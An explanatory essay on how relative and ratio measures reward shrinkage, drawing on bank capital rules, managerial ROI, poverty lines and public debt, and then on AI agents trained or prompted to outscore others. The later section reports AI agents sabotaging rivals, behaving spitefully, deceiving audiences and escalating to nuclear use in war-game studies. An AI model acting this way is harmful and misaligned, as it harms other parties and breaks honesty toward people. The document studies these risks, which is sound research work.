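*Did the EBA capital exercise cause a credit crunch* (Mésonnier and Monks, 2015) uses monthly bank balance sheets from the euro area. For each percentage point by which a banking group had to raise its capital ratio, its banks' annual loan growth was 1.2 percentage points lower over nine months. In the countries studied, banks that didn't have to raise their ratios apparently did not make up for the slower loan growth at those that did.

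In Portugal, the exercise also changed which firms could borrow. *When losses turn into loans* (2019) found that the affected banks cut lending overall but shifted credit towards distressed firms whose likely loan losses they had understated. A bank whose capital ratio is under pressure has a reason to do this. Writing off a worthless loan of 3 would reduce its capital from 8 to 5, but it can delay reporting the loss by lending the firm enough to keep up its payments. The study estimates that the resulting shift of workers and capital towards weaker firms explained 20% of a decline in productivity.

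### How much of the improvement was shrinkage?

The regulator gave a more favourable account. The EBA's *Final report on the implementation of Capital Plans* (2012) covers 27 banks that had a combined capital shortfall of €76 billion. They closed it with €115.7 billion of measures, of which 72% increased capital and 28% reduced risk-weighted assets. Measures that cut lending equalled only 0.87% of the banks' risk-weighted assets. Asset sales, mostly outside the banks' main business, equalled another 1.6%. The EBA concluded that the exercise had not directly led to a significant fall in lending.

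These figures describe what the banks did, but not what they would have done without the exercise. If they would have raised much of the capital anyway, as the unlisted banks did, the rule's extra effect could still have been mostly shrinkage. The plans also had to avoid reducing lending, so the banks had a reason not to describe their measures as lending cuts.

Some of the new capital existed only on paper. Regulators don't count all of a bank's book equity as capital. They first deduct items that would be of little use in a crisis, such as goodwill, which is the amount a bank paid for another business beyond the value of its separate assets. A bank can therefore report more regulatory capital if its national supervisor allows smaller deductions. Gropp, Mosk and colleagues (2024), in *Supranational Rules, National Discretion*, split the average listed bank's improvement of about 2 percentage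 points between 2010 and 2012 into its sources:

| Source of the higher ratio | Percentage points | Part of the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller deductions from capital | 0.80 | 40% |
| Lower risk-weighted assets | 0.61 | 30% |
| More book equity | 0.60 | 30% |

On this breakdown, asset cuts explain about as much as the EBA said. But Gropp and colleagues found that the listed banks would not have improved materially compared with unlisted ones without the smaller deductions. The cost of insuring against a listed bank's default didn't fall relative to other banks, which suggests investors didn't think the exercise had made the listed banks safer.

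This is hard to reconcile fully with the earlier study, in which lower risk-weighted assets explained the improvement over the comparison group. The two studies compared the banks in different ways. Neither found that the requirement brought in much extra money from shareholders, but it is uncertain how much of the improvement came from real shrinkage. The evidence that borrowers lost credit is stronger because it comes from loan data and a separate study of bank balance sheets.

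Banks seem to prefer shrinking in other settings too. Eber and Minoiu found that banks reduced their leverage by 7% under stricter supervision, two thirds of it by cutting assets. They cut securities much more than loans, so borrowers may have suffered less than the total cut in assets suggests.

### A shortfall in dollars

In 2009 American regulators had set a different kind of target, based on a test of whether the 19 largest bank holding companies could survive a deeper recession and keep lending. Ten fell short by a total of $74.6 billion, according to Risk.net's *US banks require $74.6 billion in additional capital, stress tests reveal*. Bank of America had the largest shortfall, at $33.9 billion, as Wagner and Aversa (2009) reported in *10 big banks need to raise $75B in new capital*.

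A bank told to raise $2 billion in capital couldn't meet the target by lending $20 billion less. It could count money from some asset sales, but it had to end up with more capital. Banks that couldn't raise enough privately would have to accept capital from the US Treasury, along with strict limits on executives' pay.

The banks raised nearly $60 billion in new ordinary shares within a few weeks and more than $125 billion by the end of the year, according to Hanson and colleagues. The Federal Reserve (2009) reported in November that the ten banks with shortfalls had increased their core capital by more than $77 billion. Compulsion may have helped, because investors had no reason to treat a forced share sale as a bad sign.

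The American results are hard to compare with Europe's because share prices were recovering in the spring of 2009, the Treasury backed the American banks, and there was no group of similar banks without a target. American bank lending also fell sharply that year. The results show that large banks can raise capital quickly when they have to, but not how much lending the dollar target preserved.

Hanson and colleagues propose applying the same idea in ordinary regulation by dividing capital by this year's assets or last year's, whichever are larger. The bank with 8 of capital and 100 of assets would then need 10 of capital to reach 10%, even if it cut its assets to 80. Shrinking wouldn't bring it any closer to the target for a year. *Strengthening and Streamlining Bank Capital Regulation* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2017) similarly recommends that regulators focus on dollars of new capital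 after a shock, to avoid putting too much pressure on banks to shrink.

In July 2013 the EBA (2013) replaced its 9% target with a minimum amount of capital in euros, based on what each bank had needed to meet the target in June 2012. Under a ratio alone, the bank that had shrunk to 80 of assets and 8 of capital could shrink again to 60, pay 2 to its shareholders and stay at 10%. A minimum of 8 would prevent that payment. National supervisors could make exceptions for banks that were restructuring or reducing their risks, since those banks might have good reasons to shrink. The EBA (2014) repealed the minimum in December 2014, after the largest banks had strengthened their capital.

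### Return on investment and residual income

Companies have a similar problem when they judge managers by return on investment, which is profit divided by the money invested. One result is Prahalad and Hamel's "denominator management". Another is that a successful manager may reject projects that would make the company richer.

Suppose a division earns 20 a year on an investment of 100, and the company's capital costs 10% a year. The manager can invest another 50 in a project that would earn 7.5 a year, or 15%. The project is worth doing, because it would earn 2.5 a year more than its capital costs. But it would lower the division's return from 20% to 18.3%, so a manager paid according to the percentage return would turn it down.

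Residual income is profit minus a charge for the capital used. The project raises it from 10 (20 minus 10) to 12.5 (27.5 minus 15), so a manager judged on residual income would accept the project.

The same manager might also close good businesses. Suppose half of the original division's investment earns 25% and the other half earns 15%. If the manager sells the weaker half for the 50 invested in it and returns the money to head office, the two measures again disagree:

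| | Investment | Profit | Return on investment | Residual income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division today | 100 | 20 | 20% | 10 |
| With the new project | 150 | 27.5 | 18.3% | 12.5 |
| After selling the weaker half | 50 | 12.5 | 25% | 7.5 |

A manager who wants the highest return on investment compares each project with the division's current average. The better the division is doing, the more good projects the manager will reject. In a poor division, the manager will accept bad projects. If the division earns only 5%, a project that earns 8% raises its average, even though the capital costs 10%.

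Residual income has the same form as the score in Dinkelbach's method, but the weight on the denominator stays at the cost of capital instead of rising with the best ratio found so far. A high return on past projects therefore doesn't raise the return a new project must earn. The company still has to set the capital charge correctly, because at 18% instead of 10% the manager would reject the project after all.

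Accounting textbooks have made this argument since 1965. Balachandran (2006), in *How Does Residual Income Affect Investment?*, tested it on American companies that began to use residual income in executives' pay, mostly in the 1990s. If the argument is right, investment should rise at companies that switched from return on investment and fall at those that switched from total profit. Investment should fall in the second group because executives paid for total profit will accept a project that adds to profit even if it earns less than the cost of capital.

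Of the 147 companies with enough data, 67 had previously used profit, 56 had used return on investment, and the old measure was unclear for the other 24. Among companies that had used profit, average investment fell from 8.8% of assets the year before the switch to 7.6% the year of the switch. Among those that had used return on investment, it rose from 9.4% to 12.2%.

Balachandran then compared these changes with earlier ones under the old pay schemes. The gap between the two groups was about 5 to 6 percentage points of assets, depending on the method. It was in the predicted direction and statistically significant with every method. But the change within each group, including the rise among companies that had used return on investment, was often too small to distinguish from chance.

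Across all the companies, investment didn't change, because the two effects cancelled out. This may explain why two earlier studies disagreed. The one that found a fall in investment had a larger proportion of companies that had previously paid executives based on profit.

The companies chose when to switch, and some may have planned to change their investment anyway. Nobody could observe the projects that managers had rejected under the old schemes. About 60% of the companies also used other measures, such as sales growth, alongside residual income. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that the choice of measure affects investment, but weaker evidence that using return on investment had limited it.

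Residual income also fails some versions of the test. A manager who cancels staff training will raise both residual income and return on investment this year, even if the company, its workers and its customers are all worse off later.

### A poverty line that falls

Britain's relative poverty line is 60% of median household income, adjusted for household size. Suppose the median is £500 a week, which puts the line at £300, and a family has £290. In a recession, the median falls to £470 and the family's income falls to £285. The line is now £282, so the family is no longer poor by this measure, although it has £5 a week less.

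The record fall in British incomes in 2010–11 lowered the median from £432 a week to £419 after adjusting for inflation, and the poverty line from about £259 to £251. Wages didn't keep up with prices, but benefits, which poorer households depend on more, kept up better. The number of children in relative poverty therefore fell by about 300,000, to 2.3 million.

In 2011–12 median income fell by about another 3%, and relative poverty hardly changed, at about 16% of the population. But when the Department for Work and Pensions kept the poverty line at its 2010–11 level, adjusted only for inflation, the number of people below it rose by about 900,000, including 300,000 children.

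The relative measure can be just as misleading in a boom. If, after inflation, median income rises by 5% and the incomes of poor families rise by 2%, relative poverty increases even though everyone has more money.

Defenders of the relative poverty line reply that poverty is partly an inability to take part in ordinary life, which costs more in a richer society. Lacking internet access made very little difference to a child in 1990, but today it might prevent a child from doing homework. The economist Amartya Sen argued that having a relatively low income can therefore leave people unable, in absolute terms, to do things that matter. He also insisted that hunger is poverty regardless of other people's incomes. On the defenders' view, a falling median income is a poor reason to lower the line quickly, because the cost of taking part doesn't drop as soon as wages do.

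The Child Poverty Act 2010 had already set targets for relative poverty, poverty below a fixed line, material deprivation and persistent poverty. Ministers later cited the 300,000 children as evidence that the relative measure was misleading, and a 2016 law abolished all four targets. The figures support their criticism of the relative measure used alone, but not the removal of the fixed line, which had recorded the fall in living standards.

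### Levelling down

Philosophers have discussed a similar problem with equality. In the 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*, Derek Parfit considered people who think that inequality is bad in itself. If a disaster made the better-off as poor as everyone else and helped nobody, these egalitarians would have to say that it was in one way a change for the better, because inequality had disappeared. They would have to say the same about blinding everyone who can see, because it would remove the inequality between the sighted and the blind. Parfit called this the levelling-down objection.

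The most common reply is that equality is only one of several things that matter. The egalitarian philosopher Larry Temkin accepts that a world where everyone is blind is better in one respect than a world where only some people are. But he thinks it would obviously be wrong to blind anyone, because the loss of sight matters far more than the gain in equality.

Whether this reply works depends on how much weight equality gets. Suppose two people have 10 and 4 units of well-being, and a disaster reduces the first person to 4. The total falls from 14 to 8 and the gap from 6 to 0. If we score each outcome as the total minus *w* times the gap, the score changes from 14 − 6*w* to 8, which is an improvement only if *w* is greater than 1. An egalitarian who sets *w* below 1 can therefore reject every case of levelling down.

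Temkin also challenges the objection's assumption that nothing can be better in any way if it is better for nobody. Suppose cruel people live happily while kind people suffer. Many of us would think it more just if the cruel were less happy, even if that did nothing for the kind. If that is right, justice can improve without anyone benefiting, and perhaps equality can too. But someone who finds levelling down absurd might well also reject this judgement.

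Parfit suggested an alternative, the priority view, which says that helping people matters more the worse off they are in absolute terms, regardless of how they compare with others. He compared the badly off to people high on a mountain, who would have just as much trouble breathing if nobody lived lower down.

One simple version adds up the square roots of everyone's well-being, so each extra unit counts for less the more a person already has. The disaster lowers the score from 5.2 to 4 and improves nothing. Transferring one unit from the first person to the second raises the score slightly, because the second person has less.

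The reply that other values matter more doesn't work when relative poverty is a minister's only official target, because nothing in the score counts against a fall in median income. The relative poverty rate also isn't a good measure of equality, since it ignores how much the rich have. If middle incomes fell and the richest tenth gained, relative poverty could fall while the gap between rich and poor grew.

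### Renewable electricity and public debt

When the pandemic closed businesses in 2020, electricity demand in the European Union fell by about 4%. The think tanks Ember and Agora Energiewende reported that renewable sources supplied 38% of the EU's electricity that year, up from 34.6% in 2019. For the first time, renewables supplied more than fossil fuels.

A little more than half of this increase came from extra renewable electricity, and the rest from the smaller total. If total electricity in 2019 is set at 100 units, renewables supplied 34.6 units that year and about 36.5 in 2020, when the total was about 96. Had the total stayed at 100, the renewable share would have been 36.5%. Wind and solar plants cost almost nothing to run, so when demand falls, grid operators mostly turn down plants that burn fuel.

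The smaller total wasn't entirely a loss, because emissions fell too. If people use less electricity because their appliances are more efficient, both the higher share and the smaller total are good news. But the share also rises if people use less because their workplaces have closed, and a government could even raise it by cutting off customers whenever gas plants were running.

Public debt as a percentage of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year, instead worsens when the economy shrinks. Governments usually want this ratio to fall, but a lower GDP raises it. Greece's government debt grew by only 6% between 2009 and 2014, from about €301 billion to €320 billion. GDP fell by a quarter, from about €238 billion to €178 billion, so the debt ratio rose from 127% to 180%. If GDP had stayed at its 2009 level, the ratio in 2014 would have been about 134%.

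The direction of the target decides whether a ratio rewards shrinkage. The table shows what happens when one quantity falls by a fifth and the other stays the same:

| Ratio | What shrinks | Before | After | Target | Does the score improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ÷ assets | Assets | 8% | 10% | Higher | Yes |
| Profit ÷ investment | Investment | 20% | 25% | Higher | Yes |
| Family's income ÷ median | Median | 58% | 72.5% | Higher | Yes |
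| Renewable ÷ all electricity | All electricity | 35% | 43.75% | Higher | Yes |
| Debt ÷ GDP | GDP | 60% | 75% | Lower | No |
| Assets ÷ capital | Assets | 12.5 | 10 | Lower | Yes |

The last row inverts the bank's capital ratio, dividing assets by capital. The goal is now to lower the ratio, and cutting assets still helps because assets are now the numerator. Inverting the ratio therefore doesn't remove the flaw. A measure has this flaw if its target gets easier to reach when the quantity people want to protect shrinks.

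The debt ratio can still improve in a shrinking economy if debt falls by a larger fraction than GDP. Suppose a government owes 60 and GDP is 100. It cuts useful spending, which reduces its debt to 55 and GDP to 95, so the ratio falls from 60% to 57.9%. The lost production by itself raises the ratio, but it may not raise it enough to deter the government from making the cuts.

Anything that makes GDP look larger also helps a government meet a target for a lower debt ratio. In 2015 Ireland's GDP rose by about a quarter, largely because multinational companies moved valuable assets such as patents there. The debt ratio fell from 104% to 77% that year, although the government owed almost as much as before.

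## AI agents trained or told to beat others

Developers of AI systems use relative scores too. Often these are a convenient and harmless way to measure progress. But if the agents can affect one another's results, training on such a score can reward an agent for making everyone worse off, including itself.

### How a relative score gets in

In zero-sum self-play, a system competes against copies of itself in a game where one side's win is the other's loss, and training reinforces whatever the winner did. AlphaGo learned much of its skill at the board game Go this way. *SPIRAL* (2025) applies the method to language models playing two-player text games, and *GameSmith* (2026) scales it up with synthesised games.

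Developers can also run many agents side by side and keep only the top scorer, or rank agents by how often they beat one another. A prompt (the text instructions given to a model) can set a relative goal without any training, for example when a user asks an agent to finish first.

Competition for an audience can have bad effects even if nobody wants to hurt a rival. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised language models for competitive success in simulated markets, elections and social media. In the markets, sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. In the elections, vote share rose by 4.9% and disinformation by 22.3%. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%. This happened even when the models had instructions to stay truthful. But deception gained these models customers, so we can't tell from the results whether a model would give up its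 own sales to hurt a competitor.

### When the comparison is harmless

Many developers train models on mathematics and programming with group-relative policy optimisation, which the company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a checker gives each answer a reward. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

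Suppose a model writes four answers to a maths problem and only one is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the average is 0.25. Subtracting the average gives the right answer a score of 0.75 and each wrong answer a score of −0.25, before the division.

This score is relative because an answer's score falls when another answer does better. It also doesn't depend on the total, since all four answers score zero whether they are all right or all wrong. But the model writes each answer separately and the checker marks each one separately, so one answer can't lower another's reward, and the only way to raise an answer's score is to improve that answer.

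The mathematics gives the same result. For each answer, training adjusts the model by

(*r* − *b*) × ∇log π

where *r* is the reward, *b* is the amount subtracted, and ∇log π is the direction of change that makes that answer more likely. Averaged over all the answers the model might write, ∇log π is zero, because the probabilities always add up to 1. Subtracting the same *b* from every reward therefore leaves the average adjustment unchanged. The group average does depend slightly on each answer, since each one counts towards it, but with four answers this just makes the average adjustment a quarter smaller. Dividing by the standard deviation gives some questions more weight than others, but it still doesn't let one answer harm another.

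### When the agents share an environment

Suppose the four attempts are four agents that share a computer. Each can complete 10 tasks if the others leave it alone. One agent spends time slowing the others down, so it completes 6 tasks and they complete 2 each. The average is 3, so the saboteur scores 6 − 3 = 3 and the others each score 2 − 3 = −1. If all four had worked normally, each would have completed 10 tasks and scored zero.

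Training would therefore reinforce the sabotage, even though the total fell from 40 tasks to 12 and the saboteur itself completed four fewer. The earlier proof does not apply here, because the saboteur's behaviour changes the amount the method subtracts from its reward. If the method had subtracted a fixed 10, the saboteur would have scored −4.

Players in zero-sum self-play also share an environment, and each can gain only at the other's expense. This is harmless in Go, where captured stones have no use outside the game. But a player that has learned to raise its own score and one that has learned to lower its opponent's earn the same rewards during training, so their scores can't distinguish them. They would behave differently only in a game that both players could gain from.

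### How an AI system could become spiteful

In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton define a spiteful agent as one that, at least under some conditions, wants to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself. An agent that sabotages a rival only to win a prize isn't spiteful in this sense. They worry that spite would make AI systems more likely to fight instead of settling, because a spiteful agent minds a destructive conflict less if its opponent also suffers.

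Selecting the agent with the highest score can produce spite. Suppose four agents score 52, 50, 49 and 45, and the developer copies only the best. The second agent could give up 6 points to lower each of the others' scores by 9. The scores would then be 43, 44, 40 and 36, and the developer would copy the second agent, although the total would have fallen from 196 to 163. If the developer instead kept every agent with at least 48 points, the second agent would lose its place by sabotaging the others.

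This kind of selection doesn't reward a large lead. The second agent would also have won with 7 points against 6, so there is no fixed limit on how much it could give up for each point its rivals lose. The agent with 52 points didn't need to harm anyone, but if luck affects the scores, even the favourite can improve its chances by harming the others.

Macé and colleagues describe three other ways an AI could become spiteful. Spite can help an agent in bargaining, because others may give in if they believe it would accept large losses to hurt them. A model can also learn spite by imitating people who retaliate when it doesn't benefit them. Or it can generalise badly from its training, for example by turning a useful habit of punishing cheats into a general preference for punishing.

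### Three explanations for the same choice

A model may lower everyone's score to get ahead because it was prompted to, because it misread the game, or because it prefers to be ahead even when nobody has asked for that.

Suppose a model can choose between three outcomes: 10 points for itself and 12 for its opponent, 8 and 2, or 1 and 1. A model that maximizes its own points should choose the first, one that maximizes its lead the second, and one that minimizes its opponent's points the third. The choice reveals a preference only if the prompt doesn't hint at a contest, the model can correctly state the points in each outcome, and there is no later round in which it could gain from having harmed the opponent.

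The prisoner's dilemma, which researchers often use, is a poor test of whether an agent is self-interested or wants to hurt its partner, because both kinds of agent tend to defect. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting always earns a player more in a single round, but both players earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) simulated a repeated version with simple agents, not language models. Purely self-interested agents both defected in 99.9% of rounds, and agents that cared only about hurting their partner both defected in 100%.

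### Giving up points to cut an opponent's score

In December 2025, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, tested eight language models for behaviour that resembles envy. Each model chose one of four ways to allocate points to itself and another model. Next, it learned whether it was ahead or behind, and by a little or a lot, and could change its choice. It then saw a choice that the researchers had assigned to the other model, and could change its own again. The researchers ran 896 such conversations for each of three sets of options. One set was:

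| Option | Model's points | Other model's points | Model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| D | −3 | −5 | 2 |

Choosing B gives a model 1 point fewer than choosing A and gives its opponent 5 fewer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 chose B every time, and GPT-5-mini explained a choice of B by saying that it balanced its own score against its position relative to the other model. These choices fit a mild preference for being ahead, but they also fit a dislike of unequal outcomes that is stronger when the other side has more.

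In one conversation, Qwen-3-30B switched from A to C after an aggressive move by its opponent. The switch lowered its own score by 4 points and its opponent's by 8. Ramamoorthy and colleagues describe this as putting relative position ahead of points, but that can't fully explain the choice, because B would have given Qwen the same lead while lowering its score by only 1 point. Qwen may have been punishing its opponent, or it may have failed to consider B.

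At least one model, DeepSeek, seems to have misread the numbers. One option would have given it −3 points and its opponent −4, putting DeepSeek ahead by one point, but its output described this as a one-point difference in the opponent's favour.

The prompt may also have encouraged competition. It described the task as a 100-point evaluation and then showed each model whether it was ahead or behind, so finishing first could reasonably be interpreted as the goal.

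Other problems make the overall results hard to interpret. The researchers say that a model's points and its lead rise together in their second set of options, but in the printed options the lead grows as the model's own points fall, from 5 points for the model and 7 for its opponent to −1 and −6. If the models saw those options, this set is the best of the three for testing a preference for leading. Llama 4 Maverick moved towards the more destructive options in this set, even though they gave it fewer points. The study's "self-first" score is supposed to measure how much a model cares about its own points, but the formula gives a higher score to a model that takes fewer points.

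The models also filled in questionnaires adapted from research on human envy. Gemini 2.0 Flash called it "infuriating" that another model might be more intelligent. Ramamoorthy and colleagues acknowledge that such answers may describe emotions the models don't have. The models' choices about points are better evidence because they at least involve a trade-off.

### Aggressive strategies that win and lose

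In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (January 2025), Willis, Du and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. For each model and style of prompt, they collected 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies. They turned these into programs and had every program play every other for 1,000 rounds. In each round, each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 and the other got nothing.

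Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, repeated the experiment with four newer models. The table shows average points per 1,000-round match with the standard prompt:

| Model | Each of two cooperators | Aggressor against a cooperator | Cooperator against an aggressor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 3,000 | 2,090 | 1,550 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2,990 | 1,420 | 1,410 |
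| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2,982 | 1,893 | 1,890 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3,000 | 1,244 | 1,239 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,998 | 2,400 | 2,397 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 3,000 | 1,079 | 1,074 |

In every row, the aggressor finishes ahead of the cooperator, but both have far fewer points than two cooperators would. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies won by 5 points but gave up 1,921. Zúñiga Bolívar also tried two other prompt styles, and the aggressor beat the cooperator with every style.

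The prompts explicitly asked for aggression, so these results don't show that the models prefer to be ahead. The aggressive strategies may not have been designed to outscore the opponent, since a program might defect to collect 5 points and then do badly because its opponent retaliates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's strategies often compared their running total with the opponent's without being asked to, but that comparison can also help a player notice that its opponent is exploiting it.

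The researchers then let successful strategies spread among 12 players by repeatedly replacing a random player with a copy of another. Players with more total points were more likely to be copied. An aggressor can beat each cooperator it meets and still earn less overall, because cooperators score so well against one another. Based on the ChatGPT-4o figures, if a third of the players start out aggressive, an aggressor averages about 2.08 points a round and a cooperator about 2.47. Aggression took over in only 14% of those runs. If two thirds start out aggressive, both types average 1.94, and aggression took over in 66% of runs, almost exactly its starting share.

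With the newer models, aggressive players took over in 2% to 27% of runs when they started as a third of the players. They took over in 52% to 77% of runs when they started as two thirds and the researchers made 10% of moves go wrong at random. Aggressive players would probably have done much better if the researchers had instead copied the players that won the most matches.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied larger groups in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote selfish and public-spirited strategies for three games, and 512 simulated users tended to copy others whose agents had earned more. In one game, each player could keep a point or put it into a pot, which the researchers doubled and shared equally. After many rounds of copying, groups of four achieved 65% of the game's possible gain, while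 groups of 64 achieved 4%.

A player who keeps the point always finishes one point ahead of a contributor in the same group. In a group of four, keeping it raises the player's own score by half a point and lowers each of the others' by half a point. In a group of 64, the player gains 0.97 points and each of the others loses 0.03. Because keeping the point raises a player's absolute score, the group can do badly even if the agents don't care about relative standing. The copying firms described earlier, by contrast, each ended up with less by imitating the more successful one.

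Prompts can also make agents try to mislead their opponents, with little benefit to themselves. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), agents based on the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs that could read their opponent's code. Some agents had instructions to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive when it helped. Only the last group regularly wrote programs designed to mislead, and they barely outscored their opponents. The experiment shows that stated goals affect strategy, but not what the agents would have preferred without those goals.

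### A nuclear war game with a relative goal

In *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026), Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides secretly chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and combat reduced both sides' forces. A side won the game by gaining a large enough lead in territory.

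If both sides escalated equally, both would lose forces while the balance of territory would usually stay about the same. Those losses didn't count directly towards victory, which depended mostly on the difference in territory and little on the two sides' combined forces.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the 21 games, and no model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times the game's random accidents turned a lesser attack by GPT-5.2 into a full one.

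The instructions probably explain some of this aggression. In one game, Claude justified threatening a strategic nuclear strike by citing its assigned role as the aggressor and an instruction that the opportunity might not come again. The models' leader profiles also emphasised credibility, prestige and appearing strong, and the winning condition was relative.

But the same rules led to very different behaviour. In one scenario, Claude and Gemini quickly escalated, but when GPT-5.2 played against itself, the game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear posturing, although one was slowly losing territory. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline, but with one it became far more aggressive and won six of eight. A relative goal therefore doesn't determine how a model plays. To separate the goal's effect from those of the role and the deadline, researchers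 could run the same games with victory depending on what each country has left.

### Market agents that accept a smaller share

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had agents based on Gemini Pro bid for shares of a limited resource. In the two-agent version, the whole resource was worth 2 to each agent. Each received a share proportional to its bid and paid the amount it bid.

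If both agents aim to maximise profit, each bids 0.5 and earns 0.5 in equilibrium. If both aim to beat the other, each should bid 1 and earn nothing. Yao and colleagues report that agents told to maximise their profit for the current round settled at the 0.5 equilibrium. This is evidence against a strong hidden preference for being ahead, at least for this model and prompt.

Another prompt told the agents to maximise their total profit over ten rounds and explained that lower bids could help everyone. One agent cut its bid to 0.1 while its opponent bid 0.2. Its share of the resource fell from a half to a third, but its profit rose from 0.50 to about 0.57. The opponent earned twice as much, about 1.13. The first agent noted that its share was smaller but its profit higher, and decided to keep its bid at 0.1. An agent trying only to maximise its share or its lead would have raised its bid.

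The prompt practically gave the agents the cooperative solution, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have found it themselves. It does show that a model instructed to pursue profit can follow a strategy that leaves it behind its opponent. A better test would change only the goal, telling some agents to earn as much as possible and others to earn more than their opponent.

There is little research on AI agents whose goal is to beat others. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) classified language models' reasoning as prosocial or individualistic. It left out the competitive type, which aims to maximise the gap between its own payoff and others', because the agents were maximising their own payoffs. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of 15 comparisons between language models and people, found none on contests where a player's chance of winning equals its share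 of the total effort. All the models in these experiments are also older than the leading models of late 2026.

### Skill and deterrence

One objection to removing competition from training is that competition can make models more capable. *SPIRAL* reports that language models trained on zero-sum games got better at reasoning in general. Models that played copies of themselves kept improving because their opponents improved too, while models trained against a fixed opponent didn't get these benefits. These gains are a good reason to use competitive games, but we can't tell from them whether the models also became more willing to hurt others when both sides could gain.

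Another objection is that an agent that never punishes anyone is easy to exploit. In Payne's open-ended games, opponents learned that they could safely escalate against GPT-5.2 because it reliably showed restraint. Macé and colleagues accept that making an AI system less spiteful could lead others to offer it worse deals. They expect the effect to be small, because other agents may not know how spiteful it is or may already have committed to a strategy.

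An agent can also punish others because it expects them to behave better afterwards, without wanting them to suffer. It is difficult to train agents to punish for this reason without also training them to want others to suffer. For example, if agents always cooperate during training because each would retaliate forever against a cheater, no agent ever retaliates, so training never corrects those whose retaliation would be far too harsh.

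Threats between language models may also fail to deter. In Payne's games, they led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance.

### Whether a training score becomes a lasting goal

A model rewarded for beating others during training may not have that goal afterwards. It might instead learn a narrow rule for the training game, or learn to do whatever its instructions define as success.

Macé and colleagues consider two ways a model's goals might form. In the first, a model initially develops rough aims that bring it rewards, such as harming competitors, and some of these later become lasting goals. Developers could then prevent spite by changing the early training, but only if they could predict which aims would develop and which of those would last. In the second, the order of training matters little, and the goals depend on the final score and on the kinds of solution that such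 models tend to learn. Choosing a score that doesn't reward harm might then help, provided that the model adopts the intended goal and doesn't merely act as if it had.

They aren't confident that either approach would work on a system whose goals had already gone wrong. They think both are worth trying, partly because some of the changes might take little effort, and partly because agents generally try to preserve their preferences, so a spiteful agent could stay spiteful.

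To test this directly, researchers could train one group of models to get the highest score in a population and another to earn as many points as possible, then give both groups unfamiliar games with the same neutral instructions. If the first group gave up more points to stay ahead, despite understanding the rules equally well, that would be evidence that the relative score had become a goal. Most of the experiments described here only instructed existing models. El and Zou did train their models, but to win over audiences, a task in which a model could succeed without giving up anything to harm a rival.

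## Ways to change the measure, and what each gives up

Scoring everyone on their own amount would remove the reward for reducing a rival's amount, but people who set targets often prefer comparisons. A comparison can cancel luck that affects everyone. For example, if a salesperson's results depend on effort, the economy and personal luck, subtracting the average result of their colleagues removes the effect of a boom or a recession.

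Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), sets out the informativeness principle, which holds that extra information is worth using in someone's pay only if it adds to what the results already reveal about what that person did. Colleagues' results meet this test when the same outside events affect everyone. Holmström wrote in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that "Competition per se is worthless," meaning that comparisons have no merit in this theory beyond the information they add.

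Comparisons also add noise, because the colleagues have personal luck too. If each person's luck is independent and equally variable, subtracting the average of *n* colleagues removes the variance of the common shock and adds 1/*n* of the variance of one person's luck. The comparison therefore makes the score less noisy only if the variance of the common shock is larger than the variance added, which is the full variance of one person's luck with one colleague and a tenth of it with ten.

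A comparison can also put actors of different sizes on the same scale, and nobody has to decide in advance what counts as a good result. Company boards can compare shareholder returns (share price growth plus dividends) at a small company and a giant one. *From Common Practice to Differentiated Design* (Colucci, 2025) reports that 58% of performance share awards for CEOs in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, use returns relative to other companies. Some boards use no other measure, possibly because they find it hard to set financial goals several years ahead.

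A British fruit farm used a ratio for similar reasons. Each picker's hourly pay was a fixed sum multiplied by their own output and divided by the average output in the field that day, so bad weather or a poor field didn't reduce anyone's pay. But pay also stayed the same if everyone picked half as much fruit. In the middle of the 2002 season, the farm switched to a rate per kilogram set in advance. Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2004), in *Relative and Absolute Incentives*, found that the average worker then picked at least 50% more.

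The pickers had held back because working faster lowered their colleagues' pay, and they held back more when more of their friends were in the field. The farm made the switch only once, but the study followed the same 142 workers and no other farm practices changed. A relative score can therefore reduce the total even when people are kind to one another.

### Any relative score rewards costless destruction

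If a score falls when the rivals' amount, B, rises, it must rise when B falls. An actor that can destroy a rival's holdings without losing anything itself can therefore raise its score by doing so, whatever the formula.

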